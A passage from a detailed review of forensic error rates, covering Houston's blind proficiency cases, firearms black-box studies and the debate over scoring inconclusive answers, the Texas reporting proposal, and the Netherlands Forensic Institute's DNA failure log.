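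Hidden cases also differ from casework in ways that vary by section. The biology section's hidden cases each contain one person's DNA, so they are easier than real cases with mixtures from several people. The hidden print cases involve only non-violent crimes, such as burglary and car theft. This is because examiners would have to search prints from violent crimes in state and federal databases, where staff volunteers are registered under their real names. The firearms cases are deliberately difficult.

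### Firearms: 570 determinations in 51 cases

The firearms programme continued, and Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe the 51 cases that the laboratory reported between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners made 570 determinations, most of them comparisons between two items. There were no false identifications and no false eliminations. The laboratory could not establish the true answer for 12 bullet comparisons, because nobody had marked the items or the ink had rubbed off. Another 29 determinations concerned fragments and other items that were not fit for comparison, as the examiners correctly reported. These are the other 529:

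| Reported conclusion | Bullets, same gun | Bullets, different guns | Cartridge cases, same gun | Cartridge cases, different guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 83 | 0 | 184 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 109 | 59 | 10 | 47 |
| Elimination | 0 | 13 | 0 | 24 |

The paper reports an inconclusive rate of 40.3%, but the denominator includes the 29 unfit items. As a share of comparisons whose true answer was identification or elimination, the rate is 42.5%. Examiners answered "inconclusive" much more often when the items came from different guns (74%) than when they came from the same gun (31%).

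In Houston, examiners compared bullets from different guns 72 times without a false identification. They eliminated 13, all because of a difference in class characteristics, and called the other 59 inconclusive. On this evidence, they were more cautious than the participants in the 2023 bullet test, who made false identifications in 19% of their answers on the hard bullets. The Houston examiners never eliminated a bullet on its fine scratches alone, so the comparison would not have helped a suspect whose gun had the same rifling as the gun that fired the bullet.

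Examiners were about 13 times as likely to report an inconclusive result on cartridge cases from different guns as on cartridge cases from the same gun. For bullets the ratio was only 1.4. A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean that the evidence favours neither answer would be roughly right about the bullets in this study but wrong about the cartridge cases. These ratios come from one laboratory's tests, and a few unusual tests could have affected them considerably.

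A few cases can matter so much because the 570 determinations are not independent. The cases contained between 2 and 41 items, with a median of 9. Ten bullets from one gun can be paired in 45 ways. If the gun marks bullets poorly, an examiner may call all 45 pairs inconclusive for that reason alone. If she mistakes a manufacturing mark shared by two guns for a mark unique to one, she may repeatedly make the same false identification. The same two examiners also agree all the conclusions in a case.

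Statisticians often correct for this by calculating an effective sample size,

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of determinations, *m* is the average number per case, and *ρ* is the correlation between determinations in the same case. If *ρ* is zero, every determination counts in full. If *ρ* is 1, each case counts once.

Only the 143 comparisons of items from different guns could have produced a false identification. If they were independent, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 2.1%. Neuman and colleagues do not report how many of the 51 cases these comparisons came from. Suppose they came from 20 cases, with about seven comparisons in each. If the correlation within a case were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 35 and the upper bound about 8.2%. If the correlation were 1, the upper bound would be 13.9%.

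Nobody can estimate the correlation between errors from a record that contains none. The 2023 bullet test suggests that the correlation is high, because participants who made one false identification usually made more. A witness could truthfully tell a jury that Houston's examiners had made 570 determinations without an error, but the jury would probably think the record proved much more than it does. Counting cases is safer, and 51 cases without an unsatisfactory result give an upper bound of 5.7% on the share of cases with one.

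The second examiner can ordinarily see the first examiner's conclusion. In these hidden cases, the laboratory documented only one disagreement over a conclusion after it began a formal consultation policy in 2018. By contrast, examiners in 8 of the 40 blind verifications from 2015 to 2018 consulted because they had reached different conclusions. The two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty, but the contrast fits the European field study in which examiners disagreed more often when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion.

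### What counted as satisfactory

"Satisfactory" does not always mean that the report was correct. In print processing, analysts try to make fingerprints on an object visible. A case passes if they develop prints or, failing that, if they used the right sequence of techniques. The second criterion is understandable, since a volunteer who handles a can may not leave a usable print. But it checks only whether analysts followed the method, so a method that failed to reveal usable prints could pass every time.

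Print comparison has a similar rule. Examiners search a print in the local database, which returns a list of candidates. If the examiner reports no match, a manager checks the list, and the case passes if the person who made the print was not on it. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), a study of 376 prints from 144 hidden cases, shows how much this rule can matter. The study came from the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a research centre that worked with the laboratory.

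Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, and they missed the right person only twice when the database search had listed that person as a candidate. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints, although everyone who made the prints was in the database. The right person was among the top ten candidates in only 41.7% of searches, compared with an estimated 53.4% for prints of that quality. Poor prints caused most of the misses. Software scored each print's clarity from 0 to 100, and prints scoring above 65 were more than twice as likely to lead to a correct conclusion as prints scoring below 45.

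For an evaluation of examiners, the relevant number is two misses, because it would be unfair to blame an examiner for missing someone who was not on her list. A detective who wants to know how often "no match" is wrong needs to count all the misses, including those caused by the software. Since the programme is supposed to test the whole system, its results should include both numbers.

The blood alcohol results were consistently low, which the scoring rule hides. Moral and colleagues report that every sample prepared at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres measured between 0.073 and 0.078. If the legal limit is 0.08, a driver with any of these results would have been reported as under it. All the results passed because the laboratory allows a margin of about 9%. The average result was also low at each of the other four concentrations, by between 0.4% and 4%. The laboratory found that evaporation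 and breakdown of the alcohol were negligible, though the vendor's stated concentrations could have been slightly too high.

This offset favours drivers, which gives some reassurance about false positives near the limit. The hidden cases do not test that risk directly, because no sample had a concentration between zero and 0.08. The measured results are still far more useful than the passes, because Moral and colleagues could use them to compare eight analysts, three instruments and two pipettes. They found no significant differences.

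In firearms, an inconclusive answer passes if it is technically sound, and the section's own managers decide whether it is. The managers often expected an inconclusive answer when they made the evidence but did not consistently record this beforehand. In one case, the first examiner called two distorted bullets inconclusive and the second identified them as coming from the same gun. After discussing it, they settled on inconclusive. One gun had fired both bullets, so the discussion replaced a correct answer with an inconclusive one. The manager looked at the bullets afterwards and approved the result. The examiners probably followed the method, since it requires clear agreement between marks. But the satisfactory score does not show whether the method can tell guns apart.

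Hundl and colleagues attribute all the unexpected results to mistakes in preparing the samples. In one case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, but that the quality staff had accidentally contaminated. In another, an analyst found no phencyclidine (PCP) on a cigarette that had been dipped in it. The staff had submitted the same cigarette once before, and a supervisor retested both submissions and concluded that there was too little PCP left to detect.

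These explanations are plausible, but the laboratory looked for faults in the samples only after getting results it did not expect. If a badly prepared sample had produced the expected answer, nobody would have investigated. To avoid this imbalance, an organiser could have someone outside the laboratory test a portion of every sample, then set the correct answer before submitting the sample.

Two other satisfactory cases exposed faults that a customer would reasonably call errors. In one, an analyst captured only part of some text messages from a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its procedure. In the other, a drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint processing, and their work on the drugs made that processing impossible. The laboratory added a third check.

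How much the scoring affects the error rate depends on the section. If the missed box, the contaminated cocaine and the undetected PCP all counted against the drugs section, its rate would be 3 in 284, or 1.1%, with an upper bound of about 2.7%. There may have been other unexpected results, since Hundl and colleagues give the two drug samples only as examples. Still, scoring a handful of drug cases differently would not change the overall result much. In digital forensics, one error in ten cases would raise the upper bound from 26% to 39%. For firearms and prints, the rate depends almost entirely on the scoring rule. In firearms, counting only false identifications and false eliminations gives a rate of zero, while counting every failure to reach the true answer gives more than 40%.

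Koehler wants disinterested administrators, but the Quality Division, which scores the hidden cases, reports to the same executives as the sections it tests, though it is separate from them. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (2025) lists three purposes for hidden cases, one of which is to "bolster analyst testimony". The published papers openly report inconclusive results and bad samples, so there is no reason to suspect the laboratory of hiding failures, but an outside scorer would make the record more persuasive in court.

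### The case for the programme, and the obstacles elsewhere

Neuman and colleagues argue that inconclusive results are not errors. They compare them to results below the detection limit of a chemical test, which a chemist would not report as a number, and say that forcing examiners to choose would produce false identifications. The 2023 bullet test supports this argument, since some participants made false identifications because they thought they had to give a definite answer. Neuman and colleagues also chose difficult cases to find the limits of the method, so the rate of inconclusive results in real casework may well be lower. The laboratory has described its firearms results as preliminary, and Hundl and colleagues aimed to estimate error rates once they had more cases.

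Hidden cases can also catch problems that a declared trial cannot. In 2016, a toxicology refrigerator containing 529 samples, 16 of them hidden tests, failed for almost four hours. The laboratory analysed the hidden tests and found their alcohol concentrations unchanged, so it could reasonably infer that the real samples were unharmed. Hidden cases can also expose an analyst who invents results, because he can do the work properly in a declared trial but cannot tell which of his ordinary cases are tests. According to minutes in Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), officials from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation visited to learn about the programme after allegations of data manipulation.

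Legal scholars who support the programme add that it could supply the error rates that US federal judges have been supposed to consider since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993. This argument is strong for toxicology, where the cases are numerous, the true concentrations are known and the analysts rarely recognise the tests. By the end of 2018, the programme had far too few cases in firearms and biology to supply such rates.

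Other laboratories have been slow to follow. In November 2018, Mejia and colleagues discussed logistical and cultural obstacles with directors and quality managers from state and local laboratories. Houston needed access to police records, officers willing to let their names be used, a fingerprint database that would accept false identities, and quality staff who did no casework. A small laboratory may have none of these. Maria Cuellar, one of Mejia's co-authors, nevertheless told CSAFE that the potential benefits would justify the investment.

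Examiners may become less resistant to blind tests with experience. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* reports a survey of 338 examiners, who did not hold particularly strong views on the tests. Those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them significantly more favourably than the others did. Experience with the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to start a programme.

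Fake evidence can also end up in real databases. Houston checks its DNA results against a list of staff and purchased profiles, partly to keep test profiles out of CODIS, the national DNA database. But the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) recorded a disclosure that the laboratory had accidentally uploaded two test profiles. A commissioner moved to take no further action, given the laboratory's investigation and corrections.

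The programme was still running at scale in 2025. A chart in the board papers shows 156 toxicology cases submitted that year and 150 analysed, but not their outcomes. The firearms section received 12 hidden cases and finished one. By mid-2021 the section had completed 51 of the 299 error-free cases needed for an upper bound below 1% on its error rate. Even if it finished 12 hidden cases every year, the remaining 248 would take more than 20 years. Hundl and colleagues suggest that laboratories exchange test materials and data, which would be much faster, provided that they used similar procedures and scored inconclusive answers in the same way.

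## Studies built to measure examiner error, and the Texas reporting proposal

A proficiency trial checks the people and laboratories that take it, while a black-box study is meant to measure how often examiners in a field are wrong. It scores only the examiners' conclusions on comparisons with known answers. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 21.27* (2024), in 2016 presidential science advisers found only one appropriately designed study of firearms examination, and in 2023 a group of critics counted five.

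Each item in such a study ideally pairs a sample of unknown origin with one of known origin, as Khan and Carriquiry (2023) explain in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*. The examiner answers, puts the items away and moves on to the next pair, so she cannot work out one answer from another. By contrast, participants in test 23-5262 had four questioned bullets in one box, and some assumed that at least one must match.

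Black-box studies also involve many more comparisons. Each participant in test 23-5262 made only four, while examiners in a recent study by NIST and Noblis, a research organisation, averaged 64 each, from 1,240 different sets of bullets. But the examiners were volunteers, not the random sample that Koehler wants, and they worked without the verification and review that laboratories normally add.

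### The NIST–Noblis bullet study

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,156 comparisons by 49 practising examiners. Some sets contained one questioned bullet and three bullets test-fired from a single gun, as when police have seized a weapon. Others contained only two questioned bullets, as when police have not seized a weapon. The bullets ranged from intact to fragmentary and came from several makes and models of gun.

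The two main types of ammunition were full metal jacket bullets, whose jacket covers everything except, usually, the base, and jacketed hollow-points, which have a cavity in the nose. Examiners could answer identification, exclusion (the study's word for elimination) or one of three types of inconclusive: leaning towards identification, leaning towards exclusion, or neither. They could also reject a bullet as unsuitable.

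A working group of 17 examiners and researchers, four of them authors of the study, later reviewed the results and the sets that had caused the most errors. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) describes these patterns:

| Condition | Effect on examiners' answers |
|---|---|
| More damage to the questioned bullet | More inconclusive answers |
| Glock 17 pistols with polygonal (rounded) rifling | Far more inconclusive or unsuitable answers than with conventional rifling |
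| Different guns of different calibres | Almost always excluded |
| Different guns of the same make, model and calibre | Few exclusions, many inconclusive answers |
| Same gun, two types of ammunition | Many false exclusions |
| No test shots from a known gun | Little difference for good bullets, more inconclusive answers for poor ones |

Every false identification involved two bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of rifling marks. Almost all the false exclusions occurred when examiners compared a hollow-point with a full-metal-jacket bullet and had no test shots. In a real case, a false exclusion could lead detectives to look for a second gunman who did not exist.

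The last row of the table is relevant to a dispute about cases without a gun. Scurich and Albright argue that examiners should not draw conclusions from fine marks in such cases, because they cannot fire more shots to see which marks repeat. The working group considers the similar answers on good bullets some evidence that these comparisons are reliable. That seems fair for identifications, but the false exclusions support Scurich and Albright's concern. A few test shots with each type of ammunition might have shown how much the ammunition changed the marks.

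Hicklin and colleagues recommend against summarising the study with overall rates, because the rates depend heavily on the mix of guns, ammunition and damage. The working group would have expected many more correct answers if every bullet had been a Winchester full metal jacket fired from a Ruger P95D than if the same ammunition had been fired from Glock 17s. Casework in any one city has its own mix, which may be very different from the study's.

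### The FBI/Ames study

An earlier and larger study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory does give overall rates. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.66% (0.31–1.42%) | 0.93% (0.55–1.57%) |
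| False-negative rate | 2.87% (1.89–4.26%) | 1.87% (1.16–2.99%) |

About 80% of the examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations on bullets, and a small number made most of the errors. The working group considers the NIST–Noblis results consistent with these findings after accounting for the limitations of its own study.

Even the American participants in test 23-5262 made false identifications in 5.5 to 9.2% of their answers on the hard bullets, which is 8 to 14 times the 0.66% rate for bullets. The expectation of a match probably explains part of the gap, and the suspect's pistol in that test marked its bullets unusually poorly. A juror who heard only the 0.66% would have little idea how much the risk can vary from one pair of guns to another.

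### How often two examiners agree

The FBI/Ames researchers also gave the same bullets to a second examiner, who did not know the first one's answer. The Commission reproduces the results as percentages, together with combined totals for bullets from the same gun and from different guns. From these it is possible to work out the counts for the 1,844 comparisons of bullets from different guns:

| First examiner | Second: identification | Second: inconclusive | Second: elimination |
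|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (false) | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 755 | 361 |
| Elimination (true) | 1 | 426 | 274 |

The first row gives some evidence on how often a verifier endorses a false identification, which the European field study could not show. In that row, the first examiners made 19 false identifications, and the second examiners repeated none of them. If the 19 were independent, the 95% upper bound on a blind verifier's chance of endorsing one would be about 15%. If first examiners had a false-positive rate of 1%, that bound would mean that at most about 0.15% of different-gun comparisons end as verified false identifications.

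No false identification was repeated in the NIST–Noblis study either, and the working group infers that routine blind verification would generally have caught these errors. That may be slightly optimistic, because in 18 of the 19 FBI/Ames cases the second examiner answered "inconclusive", not "elimination". In a laboratory, the two examiners would then discuss the bullets, and the first might persuade the second.

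The other two rows are less encouraging. Second examiners eliminated 39% of the pairs the first examiner had eliminated, and 32% of those the first had called inconclusive. If the bullets largely determined which of these answers was right, the gap should be much wider. The choice seems to have depended more on the examiner, and perhaps on the rules of the examiner's laboratory, than on the marks.

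Across all 2,778 bullet comparisons, including those of bullets from the same gun, the two examiners agreed 62% of the time. If they had chosen conclusions at random in the same overall proportions, they would have agreed 37% of the time. In only 1% of comparisons did one examiner make an identification and the other an elimination.

The companion paper, *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, reports how often examiners gave the same answer when they unknowingly received the same items again. On a five-level scale, they did so 78.3% of the time when the items came from the same gun and 64.5% of the time when they came from different guns.

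### Objections to the studies

Volunteers may be better or worse than other examiners, and the working group concedes that nobody should assume the 49 are representative. This matters because two of them made more than half of the false identifications. If examiners like those two were twice as common in the profession as in the study, the profession's false-positive rate would be about one and a half times the study's. Random sampling would remove self-selection, but a sample of 49 could still be unrepresentative by chance. If 4% of the profession were this error-prone, about one such sample in seven would include none of them and would put the false-positive rate at less than half its true value.

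Critics also object to missing answers, the problem that Khan and Carriquiry's models are meant to address. Suppose researchers send out 2,000 comparisons of bullets from different guns and get 1,400 answers, 14 of them false identifications. The published rate is 1%. If examiners tended to give up on the hard comparisons and would have got 3% of the missing 600 wrong, the rate for the full set would be 1.6%. A larger study would not remove this bias if the same kinds of answers went missing.

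Participants knew they were being tested. The working group replies that the organisers told participants to work as diligently as in casework, but concedes that some may have taken more care and others less, since the results were anonymous and mistakes had no professional consequences. The measured error rate could therefore be too high or too low. Houston's laboratory has data that may help settle this, because its examiners recognised about a fifth of the hidden firearms comparisons as tests. In 2024 the laboratory was working with researchers to find out whether examiners used "inconclusive" differently when they recognised a test.

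The last common objection is that the comparisons may be easier or harder than those in casework. Monson and colleagues point out that they made theirs challenging. They used steel-jacketed bullets, separated some shots from the same gun by as many as 850 firings, and did not let examiners fire more test shots. This is a good reason to doubt that the low error rates came from easy items, but finding out how the difficulty compares with casework would require sampling real cases. Hicklin and colleagues tried to make their bullets broadly representative of casework, but the working group warns against assuming that they match any particular agency's cases.

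### Whether an inconclusive answer can be an error

All these rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In the 1,844 different-gun comparisons above, the first examiners made 19 false identifications and gave 1,124 inconclusive answers. The false-positive rate is 1.0% if researchers keep the inconclusive answers in the denominator and 2.6% if they leave them out. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the error rate is 62%.

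Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that some inconclusive answers should count as errors. As Swofford and colleagues summarise the argument, an inconclusive answer is wrong when the evidence contains enough information for a definite conclusion. An independent panel, or the consensus of a study's participants, would decide which comparisons meet that standard. Dror and Glenn Langenburg had warned a year earlier that examiners could otherwise use "inconclusive" to avoid difficult decisions.

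Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied in 2021 that an inconclusive answer is a statement about the evidence, not the guns. Two bullets either came from one gun or did not, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has asserted neither, so there is no ground truth against which to score the answer. They proposed analysing examiners' answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they commit to an answer.

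*How to make better forensic decisions* (2022) explains the idea with two thresholds. The examiner identifies if the similarity between two bullets is above the upper threshold, eliminates if it is below the lower one, and otherwise reports an inconclusive result. Suppose, for illustration, that similarity scores average 0 for bullets from different guns and 2 for bullets from the same gun, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An examiner who identifies above 2 makes false identifications in 2.3% of different-gun comparisons and recognises half of the same-gun pairs. If she becomes more reluctant to identify and raises the threshold to 3, her ability to tell guns apart stays the same, but her false-positive rate falls to 0.13% and she recognises only 16% of the same-gun pairs.

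Dror and Scurich are right that a low error rate can conceal excessive caution. In the NIST–Noblis study, most participants who made no errors also gave fewer correct definite answers and more inconclusive ones than average. Eighteen of the 49 participants never excluded a pair of bullets from two guns of the same make and model, although their agencies allowed such exclusions.

Their remedy is harder to defend because a panel would have to decide which bullets contain enough information, and the FBI/Ames results suggest that examiners barely agree about this when the bullets come from different guns. If the second examiner alone had served as the panel, 361 of the first examiners' inconclusive answers would have become errors and the error rate would have been 21%, but a different second examiner could have produced a very different result.

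Other researchers count inconclusive answers as neither correct nor wrong. Kukucka criticised a study of handwriting examiners for in effect counting them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they count as neither. This is accurate, but each inconclusive answer enlarges the denominator of the error rate, so a reader who sees only that rate will still get too favourable an impression.

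Swofford and colleagues think the dispute mixes up two questions. For method performance, they agree with Arkes and Koehler that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect. For method conformance, they agree with Dror and Scurich that it can be unjustified. If the laboratory's method sets explicit criteria for a definite conclusion, there are four possibilities:

| | Examiner identifies or eliminates | Examiner reports "inconclusive" |
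|---|---|---|
| Evidence meets the criteria | Appropriate, even if wrong | Inappropriate |
| Evidence does not meet the criteria | Inappropriate, even if correct | Appropriate |

An appropriate answer is justifiable only if validation has also shown that the method performs acceptably under conditions like those in the case. Agreement between examiners does not show that they followed the procedure, since two people can depart from it in the same way.

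This seems the best resolution of the dispute, but firearms examiners cannot yet fully apply it. Under the method AFTE recommends, an examiner may identify a gun when there is "sufficient agreement" between the marks. The method sets no minimum amount, so nobody can check whether a pair of bullets met the criterion. Swofford and colleagues accept that a laboratory without detailed procedures and decision criteria will struggle to show that its results come from a reliable method. Scurich and Albright now ask for clear, evidence-based criteria too, so the two sides are closer than the argument over error rates suggests.

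### The Texas proposal

The Texas Forensic Science Commission took up these ideas after a complaint on behalf of Nanon Williams, whom a jury convicted in 1995 of a murder in Houston. A police examiner had testified that a deformed bullet from the victim's body was .25 calibre, which was consistent with Williams's gun. He said there was "no way in the world" that another man's .22 pistol had fired it. Later testing showed that the .22 pistol had fired the bullet. The examiner had named the calibre without looking at the bullet under a microscope or having the .22 pistol for comparison.

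An error rate from a black-box study would not have helped anyone judge that testimony, because participants in such studies actually make the comparison. The Commission therefore wants evidence of conformance as well as performance. The examiner's notes and photographs should show that she followed the laboratory's protocol, and the laboratory should report two tables of performance data for that protocol, one comparing examiners' conclusions with ground truth and one, like the FBI/Ames table above, comparing examiners with each other.

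The Commission illustrates the first table with results from Houston's hidden firearms cases. The counts in brackets come from the Houston data described earlier.

| Ground truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 69% (267) | 31% (119) | 0% (0) |
| Different guns | 0% (0) | 74% (106) | 26% (37) |

Both error rates are zero, so a juror who heard only those would learn nothing about the inconclusive answers. The table shows that examiners gave inconclusive answers 2.4 times as often for pairs from different guns as for pairs from the same gun. If the other evidence made it equally likely that the suspect's gun did or did not fire the bullet, an inconclusive result should move the odds to 2.4 to 1 that it did not. Examiners eliminated only about a quarter of the pairs from different guns, so the absence of an elimination is weak evidence against a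 suspect.

Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 American examiners in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* and found that, as in Houston, inconclusive answers were more common when the guns were different. They propose calculating a likelihood ratio for every possible answer, like the 2.4 here.

That calculation fails for identifications in the Houston table, because dividing 69% by 0% would make an identification infinitely strong evidence. The Commission warns examiners not to imply that a zero in the table means a zero error rate, but printing an upper bound beside each zero would be safer. If the 143 different-gun comparisons were independent, the upper bound would be 2.1%, and an identification would be at least 33 times as likely when the guns were the same as when they were different. With an upper bound of 8.2%, which allows for some correlation within cases,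 the ratio could be as low as 8.

Another problem is that the table combines results for cartridge cases and bullets. Houston's examiners identified 95% of the same-gun cartridge cases but only 43% of the same-gun bullets, so the combined figure of 69% describes neither. The ratio of 2.4 for inconclusive answers also hides the wide gap between the two. The Commission suggests putting such breakdowns in an appendix, but a separate table for bullets would better serve a juror in a case about a bullet.

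The Commission says the data should ideally come from comparisons like those in the case, but narrower tables contain fewer comparisons. Of the 143 different-gun comparisons, only 72 involved bullets, and fewer still would involve damaged bullets from guns of one model. Texas has 23 accredited firearms laboratories. If each contributed 13 independent different-gun comparisons and none produced a false identification, they would together reach the 299 needed for an upper bound below 1%. The Commission encourages such sharing, but only among laboratories whose methods are specific enough to be the same in practice.

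The Commission considers hidden cases by far the best source of data but does not require them, because few laboratories have the resources. Ordinary proficiency tests are less suitable. The Commission also builds a table from test 23-5262, but the same-gun row is empty because the test contained no true matches.

Until laboratories have their tables, the Commission wants their reports to define each possible conclusion and explain that an identification does not rule out the possibility that another gun could have made similar marks. It does not want examiners to cite black-box error rates as a measure of accuracy in the case, cite the number of examinations they have done in their career as evidence of accuracy, or claim absolute certainty. The Commission also decided that its accreditation checklist would require some blind verification, including of inconclusive results and eliminations.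 A statewide task group was to work out the details and a timetable.

### The working group's recommendations

The Bullet Black Box Working Group took up part of the Texas proposal in 2025. It recommends that agencies consider recording how often the first examiner and the verifier agree or disagree, including disagreements they later resolve by discussion. This is one of the group's 14 recommendations, all unanimous.

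The group recommends that a second examiner check every conclusion, with at least some of the checks blind. At the time of the study, 12% of participants said their agencies always required blind verification, and 27% said they always required non-blind verification. The other 61% worked for agencies that verified only some decisions. The group also recommends that examiners not choose their own verifiers and that verifiers record their conclusions before any discussion. These rules would have addressed some of the failures in Rhode Island, where the third examiner learned the first one's answer in conversation.

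The group recommends that training and proficiency tests include damaged bullets, varied ammunition and difficult pairs from different guns of the same model. It also wants specific rules for excluding a common source when the bullets are of different types, and policies for detecting examiners with unusual rates of errors or inconclusive answers. When the group reviewed the sets that had caused the most errors, it often could not tell how participants had reached their decisions, because the study had not required notes. It therefore recommends photographs for every decision that relies on fine marks.

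Examiners should not suggest in testimony that they always agree with each other. Anyone who cites the study's rates should name the guns and ammunition, describe the condition of the bullets, explain how inconclusive answers were counted and mention that rates vary between examiners. Few lawyers can cover all of this in a single question, so it may be better to show jurors a table. Agencies can compile the agreement table from ordinary cases without making test evidence, but it will not show which examiner was right when two disagree.

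## Estimating error from completed casework

Every trial and study so far has needed specially made evidence with a known answer. But a laboratory has also issued thousands of reports on real cases. Finding out how many of those are wrong would give an error rate for the real mix of easy and hard samples, unaffected by analysts taking extra care for a test. Wrong reports are hard to recognise in casework, though, because the correct answer isn't known in advance.

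### The Dutch log of failures in DNA work

The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) has logged problems in its DNA work since 1997. Its guide to the log, *Achtergrondinformatie bij meldingsoverzichten*, explains that accredited laboratories must record deviations and corrections but need not publish them. The NFI was the first to publish its records. It did so after the newspaper De Telegraaf took legal action under the Dutch freedom of information law, according to the Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie's *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2011).

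Any member of staff can make an entry, and a quality manager then grades it by potential and actual harm. Entries range from a 1997 report of a missing envelope of samples, which had slipped between a wall and some beams, to compliments from customers.

Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak analysed the log for 2008 to 2012 in *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (2014). The table adds up yearly counts from Kloosterman's slides on the same data, *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors in the Forensic DNA Typing Process* (2014).

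| 2008–2012 | Number | Per 10,000 DNA analyses |
|---|---|---|
| DNA analyses | 472,127 | |
| All log entries | 2,190 | 46 |
| Failures in the laboratory's own casework, leaving out harmless clerical slips | 1,482 | 31 |
| Failures that could have harmed a case and could not be repaired | 286 | 6.1 |
| Known wrong matches or wrong exclusions reported to prosecutors | 21 | 0.4 |

Human error caused 617 of the 1,482 failures, contamination caused 427, and swapped samples caused 145. The laboratory followed up the 286 irreparable failures and found that 111 had done no harm. Another 158 affected the investigation, but the original report disclosed them. Fourteen led to a revised report, and the effect of the other three was unknown.

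Of the 21 wrong conclusions, 3 were wrong matches, 14 were wrong exclusions and 4 were both. In 13, the laboratory work went well but someone misinterpreted or misreported the result.

At the minister's request, two professors with their own accredited laboratories reviewed the earlier part of the log, which held 1,900 entries from 1997 to 2010 (de Knijff and Lindemans, 2011, *Meldingen als teken van kwaliteit*). They read the files behind all 200 entries that had led to a revised report. Staff had noticed 372 of the 386 contaminations (96%) before a report went out. Five of the revised reports may have corrected a match to the wrong person, though the files showed that nobody had been wrongly arrested or convicted as a result. Another 17 may have corrected a missed match.

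Kloosterman and colleagues conclude that the frequency of failures was steady over the five years and comparable to that in clinical and genetic testing laboratories. The log had entries for 0.4 to 0.5% of analyses each year, and four studies of such laboratories had reported between 0.31% and 0.61%. This comparison is weak evidence about accuracy because the Dutch total includes 62 compliments, and because a laboratory whose staff report every typing mistake will have a higher figure than one whose staff report only serious failures.

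Kloosterman and colleagues also call their rates "irrelevant in the context of a particular case". In their view, a court needs the probability of an undetected error in the case before it, and experts should report this separately from the match probability if the court asks or if something points to an error. Suppose, for example, that a randomly chosen person's DNA has a one in a billion chance of matching, but the laboratory has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a false match by swapping or contaminating samples. An innocent suspect then has about a one in 50,000 chance of a reported match, almost all of it due to possible laboratory error.

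Calling error rates in general "irrelevant" seems too strong. As Koehler argued, anyone who estimates the probability of an error in a particular case has to start from a general rate and adjust it. The better reason for keeping the Dutch figures out of court is that they leave out the errors the laboratory didn't find, which are the ones a defendant should worry about.

### Why a log gives only a lower bound

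An error enters the log only if someone notices it, and this can take years. In 2006 the NFI compared a suspect's DNA profile with its database and found no match. In 2009 it discovered that the profile did match DNA on a cigarette butt from a 2003 burglary.

Contamination can be just as hard to detect. If a police officer's DNA gets onto a weapon, it looks like the DNA of an unknown suspect. The laboratory can recognise it only if the officer's profile is in an elimination database, which holds profiles of people who handle evidence. The NFI had 158 profiles of crime scene workers before 2008 and 3,060 by September 2013. Between 2008 and 2012, the number of contaminations logged each year tripled, from 53 to 160, while the number of analyses doubled.

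Kleuskens (2015), in *Forensic Science Quality Management*, lists the growing elimination database among the reasons the counts went up. The laboratory had also introduced a more sensitive method and changed its criteria for making an entry, and it logged old errors in the year it discovered them. De Knijff and Lindemans found that a quarter of all revised reports over 14 years were due to administrative errors logged in 2010, after managers asked staff to report every slip. A rising count can therefore mean that a laboratory has become better at finding its mistakes.

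*Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* describes a check in Norway that compared the profiles of 51 police officers with samples from about 3,545 cases and found 16 contaminations that nobody had noticed, or about one for every 220 cases. Undetected contamination also makes international comparisons hard to interpret. *Forensic DNA elimination databases in Europe* gives rates of 23 contaminations per 1,000 elimination profiles in Finland and 317 in Czechia. Czech investigators may be less careful with evidence, or Czech laboratories may be better at detecting contamination.

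If a laboratory discovers a share *d* of its wrong conclusions, the true number is the known number divided by *d*. The NFI's 21 known errors would mean about 23 in all if it discovered 90% of them, 42 if it discovered half, and 210 if it discovered a tenth. The log gives no way to calculate *d*, though Kloosterman expects a significant number of wrong conclusions to stay undetected.

Only the 21 gives a lower bound on wrong conclusions, because most of the 2,190 entries describe problems that never made a report wrong. Dividing 21 by the number of analyses gives about one in 22,500, but this is neither a false-positive rate nor a false-negative rate. The denominator for a false-positive rate is the number of comparisons between samples from different people, and for a false-negative rate it is the number between samples from the same person. A single comparison can involve several analyses.

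Kleuskens notes that by 2015 the NFI was publishing its log data every year. The NFI also manages the national DNA database, which has its own annual report. The Nederlandse DNA-Databank's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports that the process went wrong 16 times in 2025 and that staff discovered and corrected every case. The counts for 2024 and 2025 were higher than before because the threshold for making an entry was lower.

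### The FBI's review of hair testimony

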